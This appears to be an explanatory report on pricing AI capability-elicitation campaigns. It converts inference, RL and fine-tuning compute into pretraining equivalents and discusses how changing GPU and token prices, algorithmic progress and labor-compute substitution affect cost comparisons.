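Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended these experiments and found that, even for one game and one kind of agent, the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on how good the agent already is. For weak agents, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 took about 40 times more inference compute. Near perfect play, cutting it by a factor of 40 took about 13 times more, because even larger networks could not reach that level without search. At perfect play, a single combination minimized both kinds of compute, so neither could be traded for the other.

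### Technique by technique

Villalobos and Atkinson then estimated how far developers can trade training compute for inference compute with several techniques. They call this range the span, which covers the region where saving one order of magnitude of one kind of compute takes less than six extra orders of magnitude of the other. The table gives the largest spans they found, in orders of magnitude.

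| Technique | Training | Inference | Can a tester use it to raise a finished model's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | No |
| Pruning (removing unimportant parameters) | about 1 | about 1 | No |
| Tree search, in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Many samples, few of which can be checked | 1 | 1.45 | Yes |
| Many samples, all of which can be checked | 3 | 6 | Yes |

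The top two techniques use extra training to reduce the compute needed for inference, so they matter to a company with many users but hardly matter to a tester. For the other three, dividing the training span by the inference span gives rates between 0.5 and 1.

Villalobos and Atkinson couldn't estimate a span for step-by-step reasoning because a model in those experiments either reasoned that way or didn't, and the amount of reasoning couldn't be adjusted. It can be adjusted in current reasoning models, and much of the newer evidence comes from experiments that do so.

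Based on these spans, they expected that one or two orders of magnitude more inference could replace about one order of magnitude of training for most language tasks, except those that depend on specific facts or very concrete skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. For tasks with several reasoning steps, they expected two or three orders of magnitude more inference to replace about two orders of magnitude of training.

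Inference can replace the most training on tasks where a program can check every answer and failed attempts do no harm, such as writing code that has to pass automatic tests or proving a theorem in a formal language. On these tasks, they estimated that up to six further orders of magnitude of inference remain useful and replace about three orders of magnitude of training. For the hypothetical model, a million-token run takes 1e18 FLOP. A million such runs on one problem would take 1e24 FLOP, or 1% of the pretraining compute, and cost $5 million at the assumed token price. The model would then perform like one with 1,000 times the pretraining compute.

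Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in this case, because they extended their curve to twice the range of the data. On an easier set of math problems, scores stopped rising after a certain number of samples. They suspected that scores on code would eventually stop rising too, which would invalidate the model behind the estimate of six orders of magnitude.

Combining techniques can extend the span. In Hex, the span of two techniques together was close to the sum of their separate spans. Most combinations are expected to add less, because techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other. When answers are hard to check, the estimated practical limit for combinations is two or three orders of magnitude.

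### AlphaCode's million samples

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) supplied most of the data for the sampling estimates. Before choosing its ten answers to a problem, AlphaCode discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. Davidson and colleagues noticed that the smallest model, with 300 million parameters, did better with a million samples than a 9-billion-parameter model did with 1,000, even though the larger model had used more than 100 times the training compute. A thousand times more samples was therefore worth more than 100 times more training compute, or at least 0.67 orders of magnitude of training compute for each order of magnitude of samples.

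That calculation compares the small model's million samples with a smaller number of samples from the same model. Each sample from the 9-billion-parameter model took about 31 times as many FLOP as one from the small model, so the small model's million samples took only about 33 times as many FLOP as the large model's thousand. Using 33 times as much inference compute therefore saved a factor of more than 100 in training compute. A developer deciding which model to train needs the factor of 33, while a tester who already has the small model and is deciding how many samples to draw needs the factor of 1,000. A published rate is hard to use unless readers know which comparison it is based on.

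AlphaCode also gained less from each tenfold increase in samples. Without the final step that groups similar programs, the largest model solved 16.9% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. The first tenfold increase added 7 points and the last added 3.6. The 9-billion-parameter model also solved 16.9% with 1,000 samples, using about a quarter of the training compute. The researchers had stopped training the largest model early, which may explain the tie. Because the extra training compute brought no gain in this comparison, the rate for converting samples into training compute is undefined.

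Drawing more samples helped only because AlphaCode had a good way to choose among them. When the researchers picked ten programs at random, more samples didn't raise the solve rate.

### The rule of thumb

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, drew on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson for a simple rule. One order of magnitude more inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pretraining. Ord suggests 0.7 as a middle value and writes the rule as

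effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference.

A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, so it equals a tenfold increase in pretraining at a rate of 0.5 and a hundredfold increase at a rate of 1. The table gives the results for other multiples, calculated the same way.

| Increase in inference | Equivalent pretraining at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
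| 10 times | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 25 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 130 times | 1,000 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 630 times | 10,000 times |

The uncertainty grows as inference increases. The high and low estimates of equivalent pretraining differ by a factor of 3 at 10 times more inference and by a factor of 100 at 10,000 times more. In Ord's example, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 1e27 after a 10,000-fold increase in inference. His formula gives about 6e26, and the full range is 1e26 to 1e28.

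Reasoning models provide a rough check on the rule. Comparing two Claude models, Ord found that the reasoning version could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer than the other version could. Under the rule, this would be equivalent to 5 to 30 times as much pretraining. Epoch AI's central estimate of about 10 times falls in that range, but its estimates for individual tests varied too widely for this to be strong support.

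### Reinforcement learning in OpenAI's charts

RL is harder to convert because developers publish so little about it. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a math contest, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both charts had a logarithmic compute axis with no numbers.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compares how accuracy rises with inference compute and with RL compute. Over a roughly 100-fold increase in compute, inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope was about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same improvement. Ord concludes that 100 times more inference matches 10,000 times more RL, and 3 times more inference matches 10 times more RL.

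The factor of 10,000 assumes the RL slope is exactly half, and small errors in reading that slope change the factor a lot. His rounded percentages give 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that slope, a rise of 60 points takes about 3.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 4,000.

Ord checked the estimate against other data. He found that accuracy also rose from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference in data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in results for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold, which is close to the predicted slope.

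Ord also compared o1 with o3, which OpenAI gave about 10 times as much RL. He found that o1 needs about 3 times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts. He found a similar threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two other tests. This comparison is weaker evidence because it supports the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL, and Ord gives no independent figure for that.

Ord converts RL to pretraining by way of inference. He takes 1,000 times more inference as equal to 100 times more pretraining, roughly the gap between successive GPT generations. By his estimate, RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so the same gain would take a million times more RL. He finds this plausible because RL extracts so little information from each FLOP. A long RL attempt may yield only a single judgment of right or wrong, while in pretraining the model learns from every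 token.

Chaining the conversion rates also multiplies their uncertainty. If 100 times more pretraining is equivalent to between 100 and 10,000 times more inference, it is equivalent to between 10,000 and 100 million times more RL.

RL has nevertheless been an efficient use of compute for developers, because they started with so little of it. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Ten times as much RL would have raised total training compute by only about a third. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord interpreted an xAI chart as showing that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025.

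### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that when a model can solve a task with more inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. It adds that Ord's figures may understate the return on inference, because they mostly leave out methods such as drawing many answers and keeping the best. It disagrees with Ord about the factor of 10,000 and about how long the high cost of inference will last.

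Its first objection is that the data are limited. Ord read slopes from a few points on charts whose axis numbers OpenAI had removed, and outsiders don't know the details that scaling trends often depend on. The missing numbers are now a smaller problem. A later version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms the hundredfold range. Ord's slopes still rely on a few points from one math contest.

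Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can make RL much more efficient. In one study, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, a common RL algorithm, though with far less compute than OpenAI used for o1 and o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small share of the total. If the gain from each increase in RL compute doubled, RL would improve scores as much as inference does for the same proportional increase in compute, and 100 times more inference would match 100 times more RL instead of 10,000 times more.

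Epoch AI replies that the inference cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls sharply each year, partly because newer models need fewer tokens. To solve about 27% of the FrontierMath problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. This doesn't refute Ord's slopes, which describe how a given model improves with more compute, but it means a conversion expressed in tokens goes out of date quickly.

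Experiments on RL support Epoch AI's caution about long extrapolations. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute* fits an S-shaped curve to the results of RL runs,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness. With a start of 30%, a ceiling of 70% and B equal to 1, the model scores 50% at C_mid, about 66% with ten times as much compute and just under 70% with a hundred times as much. No amount of that RL would bring it to 75%. The ceiling also differed from one method to another.

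*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most RL runs stop well before such a ceiling, and in that range a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits about as well as a curve with a ceiling. In its experiments, extrapolating to as much as twice the compute was highly reliable on math but less so on coding and planning. Ord's 10,000-fold figure is based on charts that cover that much RL compute, so it describes what happened with o1 and o3, but the charts don't show whether the trend would hold for another million-fold increase.

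The amount of pretraining that equals a given amount of RL also depends on the model being trained. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models learn more from each unit of RL compute. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a comparison in which a larger model matched an 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much RL compute.

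*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests the tradeoff between pretraining and RL most directly. It trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, saved copies of each after 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining, and applied RL to every copy to find which split of total compute scored best. With small budgets, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pretraining, because RL couldn't make up for a weak starting model. Once the starting model was strong enough, the best split gave RL a larger share. The models are tiny by commercial standards, but the result gives good reason to doubt that any fixed exchange rate between RL and pretraining holds over a wide range.

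### A new estimate for inference

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) made the newest estimate of the inference rate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, using published test results from many recent models. He grouped the models by estimated training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. To reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while those trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. However, the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders. The rate, in orders of training per order of inference, is 0.7 using his figure and 0.86 using the token counts. Both are within the earlier range.

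The estimates from a board game, a coding system and modern language models agree better than one might expect, but the new estimate has several weaknesses. It comes from one score on one test. Developers of most closed models don't publish their training compute, so those figures are estimates. Models with more training compute may also have benefited from other improvements. Ruiloba Portilla also counted tokens rather than FLOP, although a token from a larger model usually takes more FLOP.

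He also compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had about nine times the training compute. It gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. These estimates use only two reasoning settings per model, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Larger models generally benefited more from extra tokens on harder tests, where a weak model may have no promising line of thought to continue.

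### Pricing a token budget or a fine-tuning run

Suppose the testers in the hypothetical campaign raised the limit from 2 million to 50 million tokens per run, and the model used all 50 million. By the rule of thumb, this 25-fold increase in inference is equivalent to 5 to 25 times as much pretraining, or between 4e26 and 2.4e27 FLOP of extra training. The additional tokens would take only about 5e19 FLOP per run. Even if the increase were equivalent to only 5 times the pretraining, a developer who expected to do fewer than about 8 million such runs would use less compute by running the extra inference than by training the larger model.

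If the testers had started from 10 million tokens, the same final budget of 50 million would be five times the baseline, equivalent to 2 to 5 times as much pretraining. A token budget has a training-compute equivalent only relative to another budget, so a report that converts tokens has to state the starting point. For the same reason, nobody can convert the campaign's total of 10 billion tokens without knowing how the testers divided them among runs.

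A fine-tuning run is harder to convert into pretraining compute, because the result depends on how much RL the developer had already done. The campaign's fine-tuning used about 7e21 FLOP. If all of it was RL and the developer had already used 1e25 FLOP on RL before release, the run added 0.07% to the RL compute. By Ord's rates, that would be worth about 0.02% more pretraining. If the developer had done no RL, the increase would be infinite and the formula would give no answer.

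Both results are useless because Ord's rate describes the growth of a developer's whole RL program, while a tester's run focuses on the skill being tested. The 2023 survey showed that such small runs can improve performance as much as several times the pretraining compute would. Testers who want a training-compute figure for fine-tuning should therefore measure its gain directly instead of converting the FLOP it used.

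They should also keep the token budget the same before and after the fine-tuning, or at least state it. Ord found that RL helped the Claude model only slightly at a fixed number of tokens, and that most of the gain came from the much longer reasoning RL made possible. A tester who credits the RL with the whole improvement and then adds a conversion for the extra tokens counts the same gain twice.

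### Where the rates stop applying

The rule for inference assumes that scores are still rising with tokens. On HealthBench, scores flattened early, so raising the token limit roughly 600-fold added almost nothing to the score, but under the rule it would equal 25 to 600 times the pretraining. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every release period he examined, although newer models could generally use more tokens before reaching one.

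More inference also helps less when the model can't recognize a good answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simplified mathematical model in which a developer can either train on more data or draw more answers and let a scoring model choose among them. Drawing more answers was the better choice when the scoring model was good and the task was easy enough, and its advantage shrank as the task became harder.

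Epoch AI notes that RL has made models capable of tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference, including many of METR's tasks. On those tasks, more inference improves performance only after the RL, so an exchange rate between inference and pretraining measured on either version of the model would be wrong for the other.

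## What changing prices and better algorithms do to each unit

Prices go out of date, just as measured exchange rates do. Suppose another team repeats the hypothetical campaign a year later, when tokens cost a tenth as much and nothing else has changed.

| Input | Amount | Cost at $5 per million tokens | Cost at $0.50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer time | 400 hours | $60,000 | $60,000 |
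| Inference | 10 billion tokens | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 GPU-hours | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Total | | $122,500 | $77,500 |

The later team did the same work for 37% less, so a reader who measured effort by spending would wrongly conclude that it tried less hard. Treating equal spending as equal effort is at least as serious a mistake. If the later team also spent $122,500, with the same hours and chip time, it could buy 100 billion tokens, ten times as many as the earlier team used for inference.

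In the earlier comparison, Team A spent mostly on labor and Team B mostly on tokens, but each team's work cost $130,000. After the same price change, Team A's work costs $121,000 and Team B's costs $40,000.

Whether a tenfold fall is realistic depends on which price is measured. Chip rents, token prices and the cost of completing a task have changed at very different rates, and they have not always fallen.

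### The price of a GPU-hour

Renting an H100 for an hour cost a little under $2 at the start of 2026 and almost $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Customers with fixed-price contracts signed in the previous two years were by then paying less than the market rate, so two teams could pay different prices for the same chips in the same month.

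H100 and B200 rents fell in the first quarter to about 23% below their January level before rising, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which cites data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Reports of the same data disagree about the total rise from January to October. iXBT gives 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% and 160%. Asianet also reports that rents were 9% to 143% above a schedule on which chips lose value evenly over six years. These match iXBT's lowest and highest figures exactly, so iXBT may have mistaken the gap from that schedule for the rise since January.

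Cloud companies' list prices are higher again. On October 1, the provider Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

In China, the H800, an Nvidia chip from the same generation as the H100, became cheaper to rent while H100 quotes were rising. A server of H800s on an annual contract rented for 76,000 yuan a month in August and 69,000 in September, according to SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*. Prices also depend on contract length. In October, SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* listed an H100 server at 84,000 yuan a month for five years, compared with 87,000 for one year.

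These price differences change the hypothetical campaign's total only modestly. Its 5,000 GPU-hours would have cost $10,000 at the January rate, $15,000 at the August rate and $22,500 at Nebius's new list price, so the total ranges from $120,000 to $132,500. Chip prices affect the total much more in a campaign that relies on experiments. If chip time makes up 80% of the bill, as it roughly did in METR's NanoGPT trial, a 50% rise in rental prices raises the total by 40%.

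### The price of a token

The list price of a given model rarely changes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found only one case of a developer changing the token price of a closed model in a price history covering April 2024 to November 2025. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze token prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

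Even at fixed list prices, the average token costs much less when an agent mostly rereads its own history, because providers charge far less for this cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, breaks down tokens and spending at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the spending. The text the model wrote made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the spending.

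Suppose the campaign's 10 billion tokens had that mix and the model was priced at GPT-6 Sol's rates. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists these as $2 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. The tokens would cost about $6,700, or $0.67 per million, excluding a small surcharge for storing text in the cache. Assuming $5 per million would overstate the inference bill more than sevenfold, even though no price had changed.

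Token prices fall fastest when the buyer can switch to any model that is good enough. Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the lowest token price at which any model could match each score. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond, it fell 40-fold per year.

Those annual rates come from fitted lines, which makes them look more exact than they are. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a smaller model, Phi 4, scored higher on the same test for $0.12. The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold per year. The fitted line gives 40-fold per year because it starts above the first price, at $53, and ends below the last, at $0.08. The 900-fold annual rate seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on that test, which fell about 50-fold in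 seven months on the fitted line. Nobody observed a 900-fold fall over a full year, and Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines are recent and may not last.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured prices across the whole market, not only those of the cheapest models. Statistical agencies usually track software prices by following each product's price over time. Applied to AI models from January 2025 to July 2026, this method shows prices falling 7% a year. It misses most of the fall in quality-adjusted prices, because developers tend to leave an old model's price alone and release a better one at a similar price.

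Zhu estimated every model's capability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks, then used a regression to separate the effect of capability on price from the effect of the month. At constant capability, the price of a token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly over the period, so the whole decline came from better models becoming available.

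The result is fragile. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the total change, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026. The result also depends on how far apart the capability scale places the models. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models' ranking barely changed, but the decline slowed to about 29% a year and its interval no longer excluded a rise. The direction of the change is better supported than its size. With or without those benchmarks, and with three ways of handling measurement error, the central estimate of the decline was 4.7 to 12 times the rate for unchanged models.

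A 40% annual fall means prices drop by less than a factor of two each year, far less than Epoch AI's lowest figure, a factor of 9. Zhu's index gives every model on sale equal weight, including expensive ones, whereas Epoch AI follows only the cheapest model that reaches an old score. The periods also differ, since Epoch AI's data end in early 2025.

### The price of a completed task

Cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper answers, because newer models may use many more of them. Epoch AI warns that its token-price figures don't account for reasoning models. Conversely, GPT-5.2 used roughly a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini on FrontierMath but still cost about a third as much, because its tokens were more expensive.

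Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the prices at the time. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell among the models that offered the best value.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
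| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

These results are summarized as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost per year. The software estimate rests on 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes a rise in cost. High scores also became cheaper much faster than low ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of reaching a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

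Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Suppose the price per token falls by 90%, but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as many tokens. The old score then costs a tenth of what it did before, and the new score costs ten times what the old one originally did.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of a fixed score fell 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year, across five benchmarks. This newer estimate is at the fast end of the range. The cost fell faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold per year, and more slowly in games such as chess, at 7- to 10-fold. An answer from a model scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond cost about $0.30 in early 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

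The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors match it. There is little data from before 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the earlier part of the trend is an extrapolation. A commenter on the article asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss, which can't be determined from posted prices.

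All of these tasks are test questions with known answers. For real work, a buyer also pays for retries, checking and human review, and those costs may fall more slowly. The first version of Zhu's paper reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but the current version withdraws that result. Its three estimates of the change in that price range from a substantial fall to a substantial rise, and all three intervals include zero. The main problem is that token counts were measured only once, in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months.

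### What the rates mean for a repeated campaign

An attacker who wants only the ability can switch to a cheaper model that scores as well, but a tester can't, because the model itself is being tested. The table applies each annual rate to the $50,000 the hypothetical campaign spent on tokens and holds spending on engineer time and chips at $72,500.

| What the team runs a year later | Token cost | Campaign total |
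|---|---|---|
| The same model, at its own list price (Zhu) | $46,500 | $119,000 |
| An equally capable model, at typical market prices (Zhu) | $30,000 | $102,500 |
| The cheapest way to reach the same score (Gundlach and colleagues) | $5,000–$10,000 | $77,500–$82,500 |
| The same, at Roodman and Bye's rate | $3,800 | $76,300 |
| The new best model (Gundlach and colleagues) | $150,000–$900,000 | $222,500–$972,500 |

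These figures are rough because the rates come from benchmark questions, not elicitation. But a single "AI price index" would clearly be wrong for most of the rows. An institute that tests each year's best model may need a steeply rising budget just to test as thoroughly as before, while the attackers it worries about may get last year's capability for a fraction of its earlier cost.

### A FLOP buys more each year

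A compute-equivalent gain contains no market prices, but it depends on how efficiently developers use compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models going back to 2012 and estimated in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months). This is a 2.8-fold improvement per year (1.8 to 5.3).

Researchers use such rates to calculate effective compute, the amount of compute a fixed older method would have needed for the same result. At a rate of 2.8-fold a year, 1e26 FLOP used three years later is worth about 2e27 effective FLOP. The interval runs from 6e26 to 1.5e28, a 25-fold spread.

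The hypothetical campaign's score of 54% on test A matched that of a plain model trained with 5e26 FLOP, so the campaign was equivalent to an extra 4e26 FLOP of training compute. Suppose that a year later, better methods let developers reach any score with a third of the compute. A plain model then needs about 1.7e26 FLOP to reach 54%, so the same campaign is equivalent to only 0.7e26 FLOP beyond the original 1e26 training run. Figures in FLOP, like figures in dollars, therefore need a date.

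The compute multiple can be more stable than the amount of compute. With the new methods, a plain model needs 0.33e26 FLOP to score 40% and 1.7e26 to score 54%. The ratio is still 5 because the new methods reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If they had also made scores rise faster with compute, by 25 points per tenfold increase instead of 20, the same 14 points would correspond to 10^(14/25), or 3.6, times the compute. The comparison of transformers with LSTMs showed that some new methods change the slope.

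Rates of algorithmic progress differ partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to complete a given task at inference falls about 3-fold a year. They began with open-weight models, which anyone can host, so prices should stay close to cost. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of constant performance became about 30% cheaper each year, and removing that effect leaves a 3.2-fold annual decline.

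That last step relies on a hardware trend from before the 2026 rise in rents. If the price of a score kept falling 4.6-fold in a year when hosts paid 50% more for the same chips, the same arithmetic would give about 7-fold. The estimate also applies only to the models that offered the best value. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone would explain.

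Estimates based on the compute needed to match an old score can also credit algorithms with savings that came from compute spent on another model. Epoch AI notes that developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. A model trained this way may match last year's best model with a small fraction of that model's training compute, but only because the larger model exists. An outsider who counts only the small model's FLOP would overstate how much compute better methods save a developer at the frontier.

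Converting a training-compute equivalent into dollars makes it depend on market prices again. At 4e14 FLOP per second per H100, an extra 4e26 FLOP takes about 280 million H100-hours, which cost about $560 million at January's rental price and $830 million at August's.

### Dated price lists

The simplest remedy is to publish the prices and their date. *WorkFactory* (2026), a study of training tasks for agents, used prices recorded on October 12, 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Someone reading "$122,500 at October 2026 prices" would at least know not to compare it directly with a 2028 total.

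A reader who has a campaign's total cost, its date and both price lists still can't calculate what it would cost at the new prices without knowing the quantities it used. The hypothetical campaign costs $122,500, as does one that uses 700 engineer hours, 1 billion tokens and 5,000 GPU-hours. If token prices fell tenfold, the first would cost $77,500 and the second $118,000.

### Constant prices

Evaluators can instead use a single price list for campaigns from different years, as economists do to compare output over time. Suppose a team uses 300 hours, 50 billion tokens and 5,000 GPU-hours in 2027, when tokens cost $0.50 per million and the other prices are unchanged.

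| Prices used | 2026 campaign | 2027 campaign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's own | $122,500 | $82,500 | 0.67 |
| 2026 prices for both | $122,500 | $307,500 | 2.5 |
| 2027 prices for both | $77,500 | $82,500 | 1.06 |

Constant prices correct the misleading impression that effort fell by a third. The later campaign is 2.5 times as large as the earlier one under one price list, but only 1.06 times as large under the other. Economists often take the geometric mean of the two ratios, which is 1.6 here. The range from 1.06 to 2.5 is probably more informative than the mean, because it shows how much the answer depends on the value assigned to a token.

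Token classes cause the same problem. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that which of two tasks costs more can depend on the ratio between input and output prices. Suppose one campaign reads 9 billion tokens and writes 1 billion, and another reads 4 billion and writes 2 billion. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each costs $28,000. If the output price halves, the first costs $23,000 and the second $18,000. If the input price halves instead, the first costs $19,000 and the second $24,000.

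Constant prices also require every input to have a base-year price, but a model released in 2027 has no 2026 price. Where *WorkFactory* had no matching price, it sometimes used a common price for all models of about the same size, so that differences within a size class mainly reflect token use. However, this values a token from a strong model the same as one from a weak model of the same size.

### Quantities beside dollars

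If a record lists 400 hours of work, 10 billion tokens and 5,000 H100-hours, a reader can calculate what repeating the campaign would cost at the prices they expect to pay. At $150 per hour of work, $2.50 per million tokens and Nebius's $4.50 per GPU-hour, it would cost $107,500. *PCF All The Way Down*, which reports the AI work that went into a paper, separates fresh input, cached input, cache writes and output where the software recorded the split. Where no rate was available, it leaves the cost blank instead of entering zero.

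Physical quantities change in meaning too. A GPU-hour is a fixed amount of compute only if the record names the chip. According to SMM, one Chinese customer looking for 16 servers of H100s would accept 10 servers of H200s, so the GPU-hours recorded could fall by more than a third for a job the buyer considered the same. Physical quantities also don't account for better methods. If a new fine-tuning technique produces the same gain with half the FLOP, the record shows that compute halved but not that the gain stayed the same.

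### A fixed reference model

Testers can separate better models from better elicitation by rerunning an old model with each new setup. Suppose last year's model scored 54% after its elicitation campaign and this year's scores 60% after a new one. If last year's model reaches 58% with the new scaffold and token budget, 4 of the 6 points came from better elicitation and 2 from the better model. Without the rerun, testers could mistakenly credit the new model with all 6 points.

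Compute equivalents have to be measured against a family of plain models with known training compute. A tester could publish a gain of "5 times relative to models trained with 2026 methods" and use the same family next year, so the figure wouldn't change when developers find better methods. But it would gradually stop describing what a developer would need to spend. Working that out requires an estimate of algorithmic progress, which has a wide uncertainty interval.

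A closed reference model becomes unavailable when its developer withdraws it, and even an open-weight one can become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for some old models rose, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. The test can also stop being useful once scores approach 100% or the questions leak into training data. A scaffold built for the new model may suit the old one badly, so the 4 points in the example could understate how much elicitation improved. A reference model also doesn't measure wages or chip rents, so a report that uses one still needs the quantities and the dated prices.

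## Adding engineer time to compute

Using prices from a stated date makes two dollar totals comparable, but each total still adds engineer hours to tokens and chip time. Whether that sum measures combined effort depends on how easily engineer time and compute can replace each other, and on how each team split its budget between them.

Suppose effort equals the square root of labor times compute, both in thousands of dollars. A team that splits $100,000 evenly has an effort of √(50 × 50) = 50. A team that spends $99,000 on compute and $1,000 on labor has an effort of √(99 × 1), or about 10. The second team spends the same total but has about a fifth of the effort. If labor and compute were perfect substitutes, so that a dollar of either added the same amount, effort would be the average of the two inputs, and both teams would get 50.

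### Substitutes and complements

Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much a cost-minimizing team changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 2 and labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the team uses about 2% more compute per hour of labor. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the team spends a larger share of its budget on compute as compute gets cheaper. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and that share shrinks. When σ is 1, the share stays constant.

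The constant-elasticity formula for combined effort F is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is compute, L is labor and γ is a weight between 0 and 1 for the importance of compute. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which is the square-root rule when γ is one half. The table shows the effort that $100,000 buys at that weight. The values 2.58 and 0.7 come from estimates discussed below.

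| Elasticity σ | Even split | 80 to 20 | 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2.58 | 50 | 46 | 35 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 36 | 4 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50 | 20 | 1 |

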